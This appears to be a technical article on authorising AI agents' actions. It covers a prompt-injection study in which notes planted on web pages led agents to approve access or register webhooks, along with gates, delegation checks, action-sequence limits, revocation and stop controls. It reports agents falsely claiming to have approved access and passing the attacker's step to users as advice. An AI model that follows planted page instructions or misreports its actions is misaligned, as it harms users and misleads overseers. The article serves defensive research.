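The agent approved the request every time, despite warnings on the consent page. The page displayed the requested scope as a code containing the word "privileged", and in 10 of the runs it also asked the reader to review the details first.

### Telling the model the policy

Perhaps the models hadn't learned that a page can't authorise such a change. Hossen therefore added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt in the consent scenario. It stated that the user's task was the only authority for approvals and permissions, that text on web pages was untrusted, and that the agent should refuse unrelated approvals and finish the rest of the job.

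The agent still approved the access in 7 of 10 attack runs. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 tasks in which the user had asked for the approval.

The same instruction had seemed much more effective on an earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version had the word "untrusted" in the page's code next to the planted note, web addresses that identified the parties' roles, and a consent page that used the term "OAuth". The model may have relied on those cues, which an attacker would have no reason to provide. With ten runs on each version, the margins of error are wide, and because the versions differed in several ways at once, the experiment can't show which cue mattered. Still, an operator who tests an instruction on pages with cues like these could greatly overestimate how well it works.

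The model has to weigh such an instruction against the planted note, which presents the approval as a step towards the user's goal. A program at the service can compare two values without interpreting the note.

### Checking the request against the task

Hossen's other defence is a check of this kind, which the study calls a gate. It uses a task envelope that lists the access changes the user's task permits. For a consent request, the envelope contains the program and account the user named, and for a webhook, the exact web address. The service receives the envelope before the agent opens any page, so nothing the agent reads can alter it. The service refuses any request that doesn't match the envelope.

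Hossen wrote the envelope by hand in some runs and in others used a short program that extracted it from the user's task by matching fixed wording. The summary task and the setup task produced an empty envelope because neither names a program, an account or a web address.

| Condition | Runs | Runs in which the agent sent the request | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 | 73 | 73 |
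| Attack, policy stated to the model (Claude Haiku 4.5, consent only) | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Attack, gate at the service | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| User's task names the action, gate at the service | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Task and page name different accounts, gate at the service, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Task and page name different accounts, gate at the service, GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The gate did not stop the agents from following the planted note, which they did in all 70 attack runs. (Hossen had planned 73, but the browser failed to start in three.) The service refused all 103 requests the agents sent. They often tried again after a refusal, so a gate that refused only the first attempt would have failed.

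That perfect score was certain, because an empty envelope permits nothing and the testbed offered no other route to the action. A service that refused every request would have scored the same. The 73 runs in which the user did ask for the action are therefore just as important, and the gate allowed the action in all of them.

In the harder near-miss test, the user told the agent to approve access to the account Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in all 5 runs, and the gate refused it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all 8 runs and didn't submit anything. A gate that compared only the program's name would have let Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals through, because the program was correct. A payments service has the same problem if its envelope contains "timber supplier" but not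 the account number, because a payment to the thief's account would match.

The gate also refuses some actions that users want. If the company's own guide lists a genuine webhook and the user says "complete any pending setup tasks", the envelope is empty and the service refuses the registration. The user then has to restate the task with the webhook's address. The burden depends on how people phrase their tasks, which Hossen didn't study.

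### What the agent reported to its user

In the undefended consent runs, the agents presented the approval as progress in their final reports. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that it had found the export blocked, opened the access review and approved the access so the export could proceed. A user who reads this may be pleased that the agent solved a problem.

The agent's reports were still misleading when the gate had stopped the attack. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the gate, the agent listed approving the access review as a next step for the user, usually in the planted note's words. In two more, it falsely claimed to have approved the access. The agent did not identify the note's instruction as outside the task in any of the reports.

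If the user follows that advice, she opens the consent page and presses the button herself. A gate that applies only to agents won't stop the click, because a person made it. The attacker has then used the agent to do what the callers in Microsoft's account did by phone, with the advantage that the user already trusts her agent.

The wording of the refusal seems to have mattered. In the webhook scenario, the service's error page said that it could not add the address, and every agent correctly reported that the registration had failed. In the consent scenario, the page said only that the review could not be completed, which made it easier for an agent to give a false account. A payments service should therefore name the action it refused. It should also tell the finance manager directly that it refused her agent's request to change the timber supplier's account number. If she hears about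 the refusal only from the agent, the forged invoice may influence what the agent tells her.

### How far the result extends

The 73 out of 73 result covers only two notes, so it isn't a general success rate for such attacks. Each scenario used one note, and each group of up to 10 runs repeated the same pages and task. When Hossen tried other models and wording on the earlier pages, the results varied widely. GPT-5.4 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs with a direct note and in none of 10 with a less direct note in small print. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the small print reduced the count from 10 of 10 to 4 of 10. However, an attacker can try many notes and needs only one to work.

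The websites were also simpler than real ones. Many services ask users to sign in again before a sensitive approval, or require an administrator's consent, but the testbed's websites did neither. Those steps might stop an agent without access to the user's password or phone.

The gate works only if the envelope is correct, and the testbed supplied correct envelopes. The program that extracted them recognised only two phrasings and produced an empty envelope for any other task. Software that reads ordinary requests would make mistakes, and each mistake would make the service refuse something the user wanted or allow something she didn't. The gate also took the scope from the pending request without comparing it with the task. In real OAuth, the program requesting access chooses its own scope, so an attacker could request far more access than the user meant to give a program she had named.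 Hossen concludes that a real envelope must include the scope.

The gate protects only the actions a service applies it to. If the payments service checks changes to account numbers but has an import function that can replace them without the check, an attacker can steer the agent to the import function. An auditor should list every way to get the same result before relying on a gate at one of them.

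The service must also know that an agent is driving the session, and it must receive the envelope through a channel that nothing the agent reads can influence. A company that runs its own agents on its own applications can arrange both. An outside payments service can't do so for an agent that works invisibly in the finance manager's browser. Her company would have to give the agent its own credential and have the software in which she sets the task send the envelope separately.

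Hossen didn't test stolen credentials, but the same comparison could limit a thief who can't create envelopes. If the bookkeeping agent may change a supplier's details only under a task that the finance manager has set, a thief needs more than the agent's token to change them. This works less well for an integration like Klue's, which copies records continuously and has no separate tasks to compare with. It also fails if the agent's operator creates the envelopes and the thief is inside the operator's systems.

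### What a service can observe

Microsoft found that the attackers' activity in these Salesforce campaigns often looked the same as legitimate use, because it came through approved applications with valid tokens and triggered none of the usual sign-in warnings. A service therefore has to look at how the agent uses its access. The two kinds of compromise leave different traces in that use.

| What the service can check | Stolen credential | Genuine agent following planted text |
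|---|---|---|
| Token or session | Valid | Valid |
| Network address | Often new | Usual |
| Name of the sending software | May be new, but the thief can copy the usual one | Usual |
| Records and functions used | Often new, across many kinds of record | May be a single new action |
| Volume | Often far above normal | Usually normal |
| Failed requests | May rise while the thief explores | May rise if the service refuses and the agent retries |
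| Match with the user's task | Seldom any current task | The action is outside the task |

Datadog saw the Klue attackers' failed requests increase alongside their successful ones, because they asked for tables that were too large or that the account had no permission to read. A working integration requests a known set of tables, so it seldom causes such errors. Microsoft's product now raises an alert when a connected application uses a new network address, a new kind of record or a new function. Both companies sell monitoring tools, so they have an interest in showing that monitoring works, but the signs they describe are specific enough for a service to check for in its own logs.

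These signs are less reliable for agents than for conventional integrations. Normal use is clear for an integration that has read the same three tables for a year, but an agent chooses its own steps and may have a good reason to open a new kind of record. A bookkeeping agent answering the finance manager's question about last year's taxes may look more suspicious than one making a single change to a supplier's account number. Network addresses can also mislead. Microsoft removed two from its published list of attackers' addresses after learning that they belonged to a researcher.

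Detection also depends on what a service records. Datadog notes that one kind of Salesforce log contains the sender's address, and another also contains the name of the sender's software. A service that records only sign-ins would have almost no evidence of either kind of compromise.

In Hossen's consent scenario, most of the signs in the table would have been absent. The agent used its normal browser and session, loaded the service's genuine page and submitted its form once. A service that doesn't know the user's task can't tell that request from one she wanted.

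A refusal by the gate is more informative because it doesn't depend on what is normal for the agent. In Hossen's tests, the gate never refused a request named in the user's task, so every refusal meant the agent had asked for something outside its task. Real envelopes will cause some false alarms, but an operator who sees an agent repeat a refused request has good reason to suspend it and check what it has been reading.

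## Deciding each action when it is requested

Hossen's gate stopped all 70 attacks, but its task envelopes covered only two kinds of action and did not account for the time or the agent's earlier actions. A payments service receives many more kinds of request, and whether it should make a payment can depend on how much the agent has already spent that week. The service needs a procedure that takes a request and the facts around it and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the principal.

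### The inputs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes each request with seven fields, which together form the invocation tuple. With one letter for each field, the decision is a function of this kind:

decide(P, o, t, a, S, c, v) → allow, refuse or ask

Suppose that on Monday the company delegates the job of paying invoices from Northfield, the timber supplier, to its bookkeeping agent. The agent may pay at most €500 at a time and €1,200 in total, and the delegation ends on Friday at 17:00. On Tuesday the agent asks to pay €420.

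| Field | Value for this request | Where the service should get it |
|---|---|---|
| P, principal chain | The company, then its bookkeeping agent | The verified credential and the delegation |
| o, operation | Pay | The request |
| t, target | Northfield's account on file | The supplier's name from the request, the account number from the service's own records |
| a, arguments | €420, invoice number | The request |
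| S, delegated scope | Payments to Northfield, up to €500 each and €1,200 in all | The delegation, as the company made it |
| c, time and session | Tuesday; nothing spent so far | The service's clock and payment records |
| v, provenance | The company's delegation, and the invoice that prompted the request | Signed records where they exist; otherwise only the agent's claim |

The agent chooses the operation, the target and the arguments. The service has to find the remaining fields for itself.

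Some of these fields are hard to fill today. In the paper's example, an agent charges an $847 flight to a user's card, under a limit of $1,500. An ordinary token can carry the limit, but not the chain from the user through two agents to the charge. The review also found no standard way to withdraw the payment authority if the user cancels halfway. It offers the tuple as a common vocabulary, not a formal model, so each service has to write its own rules for turning the seven fields into a decision.

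### The procedure

1. **Identify the agent and the principal.** The service checks the credential and establishes P. If it can't tell who the agent is or for whom it acts, it refuses.
2. **Load the live delegation.** The service looks up S and confirms that the delegation has not expired and that the principal has not withdrawn it.
3. **Match the action and the object.** S must include this operation, on this target, with these arguments. If no rule mentions the operation, the service refuses.
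4. **Check limits and history.** The service adds the request to what the agent has already done under the delegation. It refuses if the result would exceed a total or complete a forbidden combination of actions.
5. **Check risk.** The service looks for reasons why a person should see this action first, even though the delegation covers it.
6. **Answer.** If the risk is low, the service allows the action and records it. If the risk is high, it asks the principal.

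For a payment of x euros by an agent that has already spent u euros, steps 2 to 4 require that the time is no later than Friday 17:00, the payee is Northfield, x ≤ 500, and u + x ≤ 1,200.

The steps run in this order because a low risk score must not override a failure at an earlier step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise uses risk scores only for actions that the fixed rules already permit. If the finance manager wants to allow something the delegation excludes, she has to change the delegation. If the service let her approve a single excluded request with an "allow" button, an agent could widen its own authority by asking often enough.

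### Six requests under one delegation

The agent sends six requests, all with valid signatures.

| Request | Total if paid | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €420 | €420 | Allow | Within both limits |
| Pay €480 | €900 | Allow | Within both limits |
| Pay €350 | €1,250 | Refuse | Exceeds the €1,200 total |
| Replace Northfield's bank account number | – | Refuse | The delegation covers payments only |
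| Pay €200 on Thursday, against a forged invoice | €1,100 | Allow | Within both limits |
| Pay €200 on the following Monday | €1,300 | Refuse | The delegation expired on Friday |

A service that relied on admission alone would carry out all six requests. It would pay €1,650, and the last €400 would go to whatever account the fourth request had put on file. With the full procedure, the company pays €1,100, all of it to Northfield's real account.

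The €350 request is within the limit for a single payment, so the service refuses it only because of the running total. The refusal leaves the total at €900, so the service can still pay €200 on Thursday. Monday's request would also fail the check on the total, but the service refuses it before that check because it finds no live delegation.

Authorisation can't catch Thursday's mistaken €200 payment, because a payment for boards that nobody delivered can still meet every condition of the delegation. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between a document supplying evidence for a choice that the grant leaves open and a document asking for a wider grant, which only someone with authority over the grant can approve. The company left the amount of each payment to Northfield's invoices, so a forged invoice can set the amount. The attempt to change the account number fails because it needs a wider grant,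 which an invoice can't give.

The loss is also smaller than it might have been, because the service pays the account on file. The money goes to Northfield, and the company can ask for it back. To catch the forgery itself, somebody has to compare the invoice with a purchase order or a delivery note. If the service can read the company's orders, the company could write this check into the delegation, so that the agent may pay only invoices with a matching order. A forger would then need a real order to copy, provided the agent cannot create orders.

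### When to ask the principal

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists what a risk check might weigh: how harmful the action is, how sensitive the object is, whether untrusted text influenced the request, how complete the delegation chain is, and whether the agent is behaving unusually. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, calculates a similar risk score by rating irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity from 0 to 1 and taking their weighted sum. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval that is valid only for that exact action and its parameters.

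With equal weights, a change of account number rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 would score 0.8, and a €200 payment rated 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 would score 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the service would ask about the account change but not the payment. These ratings are invented, and the method's weakness is that a real service would also have to invent its ratings. The forged invoice also scores 0.3, because nothing about the payment is unusual.

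The review proposes three tiers. Low-risk reading goes ahead with a narrow token and a log entry, medium-risk operations need a check by the server, and high-consequence actions, including payments, need the owner's renewed approval. Applied strictly, this would send the finance manager a prompt for every Northfield invoice, which is what she delegated the job to avoid. Zhou and Zhang's approach is better for routine payments because one approval can cover several calls as long as its conditions still hold. A delegation with a payee, two limits and a deadline is already a considered approval, so asking again for each €200 payment would mostly produce approval fatigue.

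When the service asks the finance manager for approval, "Allow this action?" is a poor question because it doesn't show her what she is authorising. The review recommends showing the operation, the arguments, the delegated scope and the sources that influenced the request. She should be able to approve the request once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

### Where to put the check

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes six places where the same rule can be applied. Four are on the agent's side: beside the model, in the software that runs the agent's steps, in a wrapper around each tool, and in the sandbox that confines the agent's programs. The other two are a gateway in front of the service and the service itself.

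In an invented example, a user asks her assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email her salary details to an outside address, and the assistant proposes to send the email.

- A check beside the model can read the proposed call and its recipient. It doesn't know that the address came from an invitation unless other software passes that on, and it never runs if a helper agent calls the email tool by another route.
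- A wrapper around the email tool can block outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user asked for.
- A gateway receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without evidence of the delegation, it has to refuse all outside email or let this one through.
- The software that runs the agent's steps can trace the address to the invitation, and so has the best grounds for refusing.
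- Only the email service can be sure of stopping a message that bypassed everything else.

Checks near the model therefore have more information about the task, while checks near the object are harder to avoid. The review recommends layers of both. A payments service can't build most of those layers, because the agent and the software around it belong to somebody else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes the general point that an organisation can put controls anywhere in a system if it governs every agent, but can't put them everywhere if it shares the system with other organisations.

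The payments service should therefore make the binding decision in its own code, next to the payment records and the supplier's account number. Checks on the agent's side may stop a bad request earlier, but the service shouldn't depend on them.

A service can enforce only the limits that reach it. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system then issues a credential that permits the agent to send mail without those limits. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver any message to anyone. The Northfield delegation would lose its limits in the same way if it reached the payments service as a token for "invoices.pay". An auditor can test for this by requesting a €501 payment to Northfield, which should fail.

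Amazon's managed platform, Bedrock Agents, checks every call against access rules based on action and resource. According to the review, however, those rules don't represent the person the agent is acting for, so they can't compare the call with what that person delegated.

### When harmless actions combine

Suppose the bookkeeping agent is allowed to read supplier contracts and email suppliers, both ordinary parts of its work. If it reads Northfield's contract and then emails the prices to a competing supplier, checking each request separately would allow both steps.

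Muruaga's remedy is to record the kinds of action an agent has taken in a session and to list the combinations it may not complete. If "read confidential data" and "send outside" form a forbidden pair, the system refuses whichever comes second. An attacker might avoid that pair by copying the data into a harmless-looking file and sharing it internally, so the system can also forbid longer sequences of actions in a specific order. Each session also has budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions, and whatever a parent agent has already used counts against its helper agent's budget.

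This works if the system admits requests one at a time and the list is complete, meaning that every forbidden outcome needs at least one listed pair of actions. When the second action of a pair is requested, the first is already in the history, so the system refuses the second. No sequence of allowed actions can then produce a forbidden outcome. If the list is incomplete, this guarantee no longer holds.

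Muruaga tested the method on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attack cases. In the AgentDojo tests, he inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model resists the attack.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 cases | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
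| InjecAgent, 510 cases | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Moving data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Muruaga wrote the lists for these benchmarks, and the zeros mean that the lists covered the attacks in them. When he removed a single pair, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%. The 60.4% is more informative for a payments service, because those attacks needed only one action of a permitted kind with a harmful value in it, and the method doesn't examine values. A payments service would have to combine it with a check of payees and amounts, such as step 3.

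In AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event when the task also involved creating one. The other four succeeded because the list lacked the pair "read, then delete".

The checks also blocked legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The drop was larger for banking tasks, where completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approval available and to 50.0% without it.

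Muruaga also ran Progent, which checks the arguments of individual calls, on AgentDojo with hand-written policies. Progent also stopped every attack, and agents completed slightly more of their tasks. The AgentDojo results therefore don't show that a service needs a history of actions. The argument for keeping one rests on cases like the leaked contract, where two permitted steps together do something the company would have forbidden.

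Even there, a history of action types is too coarse. A service relying on it would refuse an email to Northfield about a late delivery because the agent had read a contract that morning. To do better, the service would have to track the information itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compared ten families of mechanisms and found that none more than partly limited what an agent can piece together from separately permitted reads.

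Muruaga's history also ends with the session, so an agent can get past the check by reading in one session and sending in another. A service can keep the history for as long as the delegation lasts. The Northfield total has to last that long anyway, because otherwise an agent could reset it by signing in again.

### Limits that several requests share

After the €420 and €480 payments, the agent has €300 left. Suppose two copies of it each ask to pay €200 at the same moment. The service reads the total as €900 for both requests, calculates a new total of €1,100 for each, and makes both payments. The company has now paid €1,300, although each check was correct when the service made it.

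Zhou and Zhang solve this by having the service check the remaining amount and reserve the requested sum in one indivisible step. The service reserves €200 for one request, which leaves only €100 available for the other. It then records the €200 as spent if the payment goes through, or releases it if the payment fails.

A timeout makes this harder, because the agent doesn't know whether the payment happened. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, and the service recognises the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the €200 into two payments of €100 or using another tool, and the new requests then have new identifiers. Zhou and Zhang point out that the usual protection against duplicates assumes a retry looks like the original request.

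The service should therefore keep the €200 reserved until it knows what happened to the first payment. The spending and the reservation together come to €1,100, so one replacement payment of €100 would still pass, but a second would not. To stop both, the service can also keep a total for each invoice and refuse to pay more than the invoiced amount. However, holding a reservation can block genuine payments until somebody finds out whether the unresolved one went through.

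### Checking again when the payment goes out

The service may approve a payment some time before sending it. Suppose that at 16:50 on Friday the agent asks to pay €200, and the service approves the payment and puts it in a batch for 18:00. At 17:30 the finance manager withdraws the payment after learning that Northfield has sent the wrong boards. If the service doesn't check again before it sends the batch, it will still send the money.

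Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that a service must check authority at the point of commitment, the last moment when it can still withhold the effect. He examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products, describing flaws that the makers had since fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval was valid when given but stayed in force after something changed, such as someone rewriting a script that a user had approved. The selection shows that real products have had both faults, but not how common they are.

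Checking late is not enough if the service combines pieces of different approvals. Santos-Grueiro's example concerns a ticket in a tracking system, and the same thing can happen with an invoice:

1. The finance manager approves the first version of a Northfield invoice.
2. Northfield sends a corrected version. She approves that too, then notices a mistake and withdraws the second approval.
3. Nobody withdraws the first approval, because it concerned a version that no longer matters.
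4. The service asks whether any approval is still in force, and finds the first. It asks whether any approval matches the current version, and finds the second. Both tests pass, so it pays.

No approval in force covers the current invoice. The service accepted different approvals for different tests, when it should have required one approval to pass them all. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires one complete justification: a grant in force, current facts, finished prerequisites, an exact match with the effect, and a route the agent may still use. If one justification has lapsed but another is complete, the service can go ahead.

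The check and the payment also have to be a single indivisible operation, or the approval could change between them. That is difficult when one system holds the approvals and another makes the payments. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact payment, and the payments system uses up the reservation as it makes the payment.

He also tested whether agents could handle such changes themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks with the authorisation rule in their instructions, and an approval or another relevant fact changed partway through. When the agents received a notice in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly finished the task without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

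A better model wouldn't help when an approval changes after the model's last turn. Santos-Grueiro added his check to LangChain, a framework for building agents, and in 23 runs where this happened, the check refused 28 writes that the unmodified framework carried out.

A refusal at this stage doesn't have to waste the agent's work. In coding tasks on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, three models wrote and tested fixes, then tried to publish them after someone had silently revoked their permission. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 fixes. The protected service published none, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent then published to a test site it had separate permission to use. The instructions had named that site as a fallback, so this result depends on someone having planned for a refusal.

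The company also has to specify whether "until Friday 17:00" is the deadline for requesting a payment or for making one. A payment requested before 17:00 but made in the 18:00 batch is permitted under the first reading and forbidden under the second. If the delegation doesn't specify which applies, the programmer who wrote the batch process has made that choice without telling anyone.

### Three policies

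Few services need the full procedure for every request. Three simpler policies each suit a different kind of action.

**Admission plus rate limits** suits low-risk read access. If Northfield publishes a catalogue that anyone may read, checking each reader against a rule would add work without preventing anything.

**A rule check on every consequential action** suits repeated work within stable limits, such as paying a supplier's invoices. The company sets the limits once, and the service applies them to each payment without involving anyone. The service follows the procedure above, including the totals and the second check at the time of payment.

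**A capability valid for one act** suits rare actions that do serious damage if they go wrong. To change Northfield's account number, the finance manager would confirm the new number with Northfield and issue a ticket that permits one change from the old number to the new one within the hour. The agent can carry the ticket but can't use it to set a different number.

| | Admission plus rate limits | Rule check on every consequential action | Capability for one act |
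|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Close to none beyond the identity check | Muruaga measured 0.24 ms at the 99th percentile on an idle laptop, without network time | Santos-Grueiro measured 0.17–0.63 ms of added delay; waiting for a person to issue the ticket takes far longer |
| Wrong refusals | Few; mainly honest agents that read in bursts | Can be many: task completion fell by 8.6 to 13.9 points in Muruaga's tests | Any correction after issue, even of one cent, needs a new ticket |
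| Integration work | Little; ready-made filters do it | Delegation records, running totals, and rules for each area of work | A system to issue tickets, and a change to every function that must accept them |
| Dependence on a trustworthy envelope | None, because the policy ignores the task | High; a mistake affects every request until somebody corrects it | High for each ticket, but a mistake permits only one act |

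The figures show that computing time is a weak reason to skip a check, although they come from different systems and so can't be used to tell which policy is faster. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole operation took 47–57 ms, and his monitor took less than 1 ms of that on average. A service that has to fetch the delegation from another company's server will wait longer for the network than for the decision.

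The main drawbacks are wrong refusals and integration work. Muruaga needed only three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences for each area of work, but somebody also had to sort every tool into a class of action, and one wrong class was enough to let attacks through. In a third benchmark, two tools for exporting data had the label "write", so a rule about sending data outside did not apply to them.

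The rule check and the capability both fail if the envelope is wrong, for example because a forged invoice influenced the model that drafted it. A ticket for one act limits the damage to that act, and a person usually sees the details shortly before it happens, but reviewing 40 invoices a day this way would be too much work.

A service can use all three policies at once if it assigns them by action and object. For example, an agent that reads Northfield's contract could then leak it, a risk that doesn't arise when it reads the public catalogue. The service should therefore record the contract read in the agent's history and apply the rule check to it, even though reading changes no data.

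## Finding unattended agents and withdrawing permission

The payments service checks that the company's delegation is still in force before it pays a Northfield invoice. That check only reads a record, which can be out of date. Suppose the finance manager who delegated the job resigns and nobody at the company takes over the bookkeeping agent. The agent is now unattended, but the service still finds a valid entry and keeps paying until the delegation expires.

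### How an agent comes to act for no one

When someone leaves a company, the company normally closes her accounts. An agent that works through her login should then stop, which is one of the few advantages of impersonation. An agent with its own credential keeps working unless somebody remembers to shut it off.

Cancelling a task may not stop work that the agent has already passed to another system. If the bookkeeping agent has queued a payment in another system, that system may still make the payment after the company cancels the task.

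A helper agent can also outlast the agent that started it. If the company shuts down the bookkeeping agent, the transfer agent still has its own token and can carry on with a job that nobody is monitoring.

Other permissions stay valid after they are needed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is authorised to buy one item and gives two helpers permission to buy one each. Once the first helper buys one, the task is finished, but the second helper's permission still works. A forgotten credential can last much longer, as Klue's old prototype credential did.

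### Agents whose owners have died

A company can appoint a new finance manager to take over an agent, but a private person's agent may have nobody to take it over. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider the extreme case of agents that run on a blockchain and pay for their computing from their own digital wallets. Thousands of independent computers maintain a blockchain, so no single party can switch off a program that runs on it. Such an agent halts when its wallet is empty and resumes when anyone adds money, and nothing on the chain shows whether its owner is dead or asleep. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, a system from 2024 whose agents already hold wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents.

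Their remedy is a deliberately fictional draft technical standard, dated 2035. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a register confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, registered humans vote on a new steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

Hu and Fangting then identify problems with their own proposal. A thief could forge evidence of death to take over a living person's agents, or suppress real evidence to keep a dead person's agents earning. A contract that transfers valuable agents when their owner dies could even give somebody a reason to kill the owner. Giving the supposedly dead owner time to object would help against forgery, but a capable agent could still hire people to pose as its owner and heir, and so gain control of itself.

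This is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how common such agents are, but it shows why a payments service shouldn't hand over a departed owner's agent to anyone with the right documents. A new owner should make a new delegation, and the old one should lapse. Hu and Fangting also observe that when nobody can switch an agent off, control moves to the businesses it deals with, which can freeze its money or refuse to serve it. A payments service has this kind of control over every agent it serves but doesn't run.

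### Scheduled work under a live delegation

An agent that runs on a schedule needs a delegation that stays valid between runs. AgentBound, the design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses two levels of permission for such work.

The upper level is a standing delegation, which the owner signs. It identifies the agent and sets the agent's widest possible scope, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The agent can't use the standing delegation to act on any service. At the start of each cycle, the system uses the standing delegation to issue a task delegation, which has a narrower scope and a short lifetime. The system also fetches the owner's current rules then, so a rule she changed yesterday applies to today's run without her having to authorise the agent again.

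For example, a standing delegation might let the bookkeeping agent pay Northfield's invoices every weekday at 07:00 until 31 December, with a new 15-minute permission each morning. If the finance manager withdraws the standing delegation at 07:05, that morning's permission may work until 07:15, but the system issues no more. Someone who steals that permission can also use it only until 07:15.

However, this arrangement does not detect that the owner has gone. If she leaves in June and nobody withdraws the standing delegation, the system issues a fresh permission every weekday until December, and each one looks current to the payments service. Only the final expiry date forces somebody to review the agent. The company should therefore base that date on how long it would tolerate the agent running with nobody in charge, which may be much shorter than the time it expects to need the agent. AgentBound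 describes a benchmark, but no results from it have been published, so only reasoning supports the split so far.

### What companies report about lost agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, announced in April that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and that only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The page for its survey report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), adds that 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. Companies do better at the start of an agent's life, since 59% said they clearly document what each agent is for and 68% said they review permissions.

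The figures come from 418 IT and security professionals who answered an online questionnaire in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents and managing them until retirement, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts handled the data. The company benefits if lost agents look common, and people who choose to answer such a questionnaire may differ from those who don't. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either side of the 21%.

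The 82% refers to respondents who said they had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, although the press release's headline puts it in the present tense. Their security teams now know about those agents, and many of the agents probably had an owner all along, such as a developer who never told the security team. An agent on a company's official list can also have lost its owner, so the 82% is not an estimate of how many companies have unattended agents.

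The Alliance contrasts the 82% of respondents who had found agents they didn't know about with the 68% who said they had strong visibility of their agents. At least half of the respondents must therefore be in both groups. A company that searched hard and found some unknown agents has better grounds for confidence than one that never searched, so this overlap isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

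The 21% figure is more reliable because it concerns whether a process exists, which a security manager can usually answer without guessing. The survey is good enough evidence that many companies have no routine for retiring agents. A payments service therefore can't assume its customers will tell it when an agent's job has ended.

### What a stop signal proves

When someone at the company does decide to stop an agent, she will usually look for three signals: the system running the task accepts her cancellation, the authorisation server revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process ends. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a counterexample in which all three succeed and the work still goes through. With the Northfield job, it could happen like this:

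1. The agent asks for a €200 payment. The payments service checks the token, reserves the money and puts the payment in a queue for another program to process.
2. The finance manager cancels the job, and the system running the agent confirms the cancellation.
3. The authorisation server revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process ends.
5. The other program reaches the payment in the queue and sends the money. It doesn't ask for the agent's token, because the service checked that in step 1.

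Each signal was accurate, but none of them covered the queue.

| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation accepted | The system running the task received the request and may have tried to act on it | Queued work, helper agents and prepared payments can go ahead |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Tokens derived from it, remembered checks and work already accepted can still take effect |
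| Process ended | One program on one machine has stopped | Remote tasks, timers and queues that it set up keep running |

An accepted cancellation is especially weak evidence that the work has stopped. According to *Airlock* (2026), a program that receives a cancellation under MCP "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The Agent2Agent protocol guarantees only an attempt to cancel. It also has no command for cancelling everything, so an operator has to list an agent's tasks and cancel them one at a time.

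Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used no AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which Python can't interrupt. Interruptible tools, which Khan tested in three of those five, stopped cleanly. An operator who presses "cancel" is unlikely to know which kind of tool is running.

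Time limits had similar faults. In three frameworks, the action took effect after the framework or the program around it had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

Even a pause for human approval may not stop every action. Five of the six frameworks can pause before a sensitive action, but in all five, another action that the agent had started in the same step went ahead during the pause, so rejecting the plan came too late to prevent it. With real models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan wrote the tasks in those runs to make this possible, though, and on more natural benchmark tasks the models made their changes one at a time.

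His fix is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured, provided no action could reach the outside world by another route, and added about a millisecond per change.

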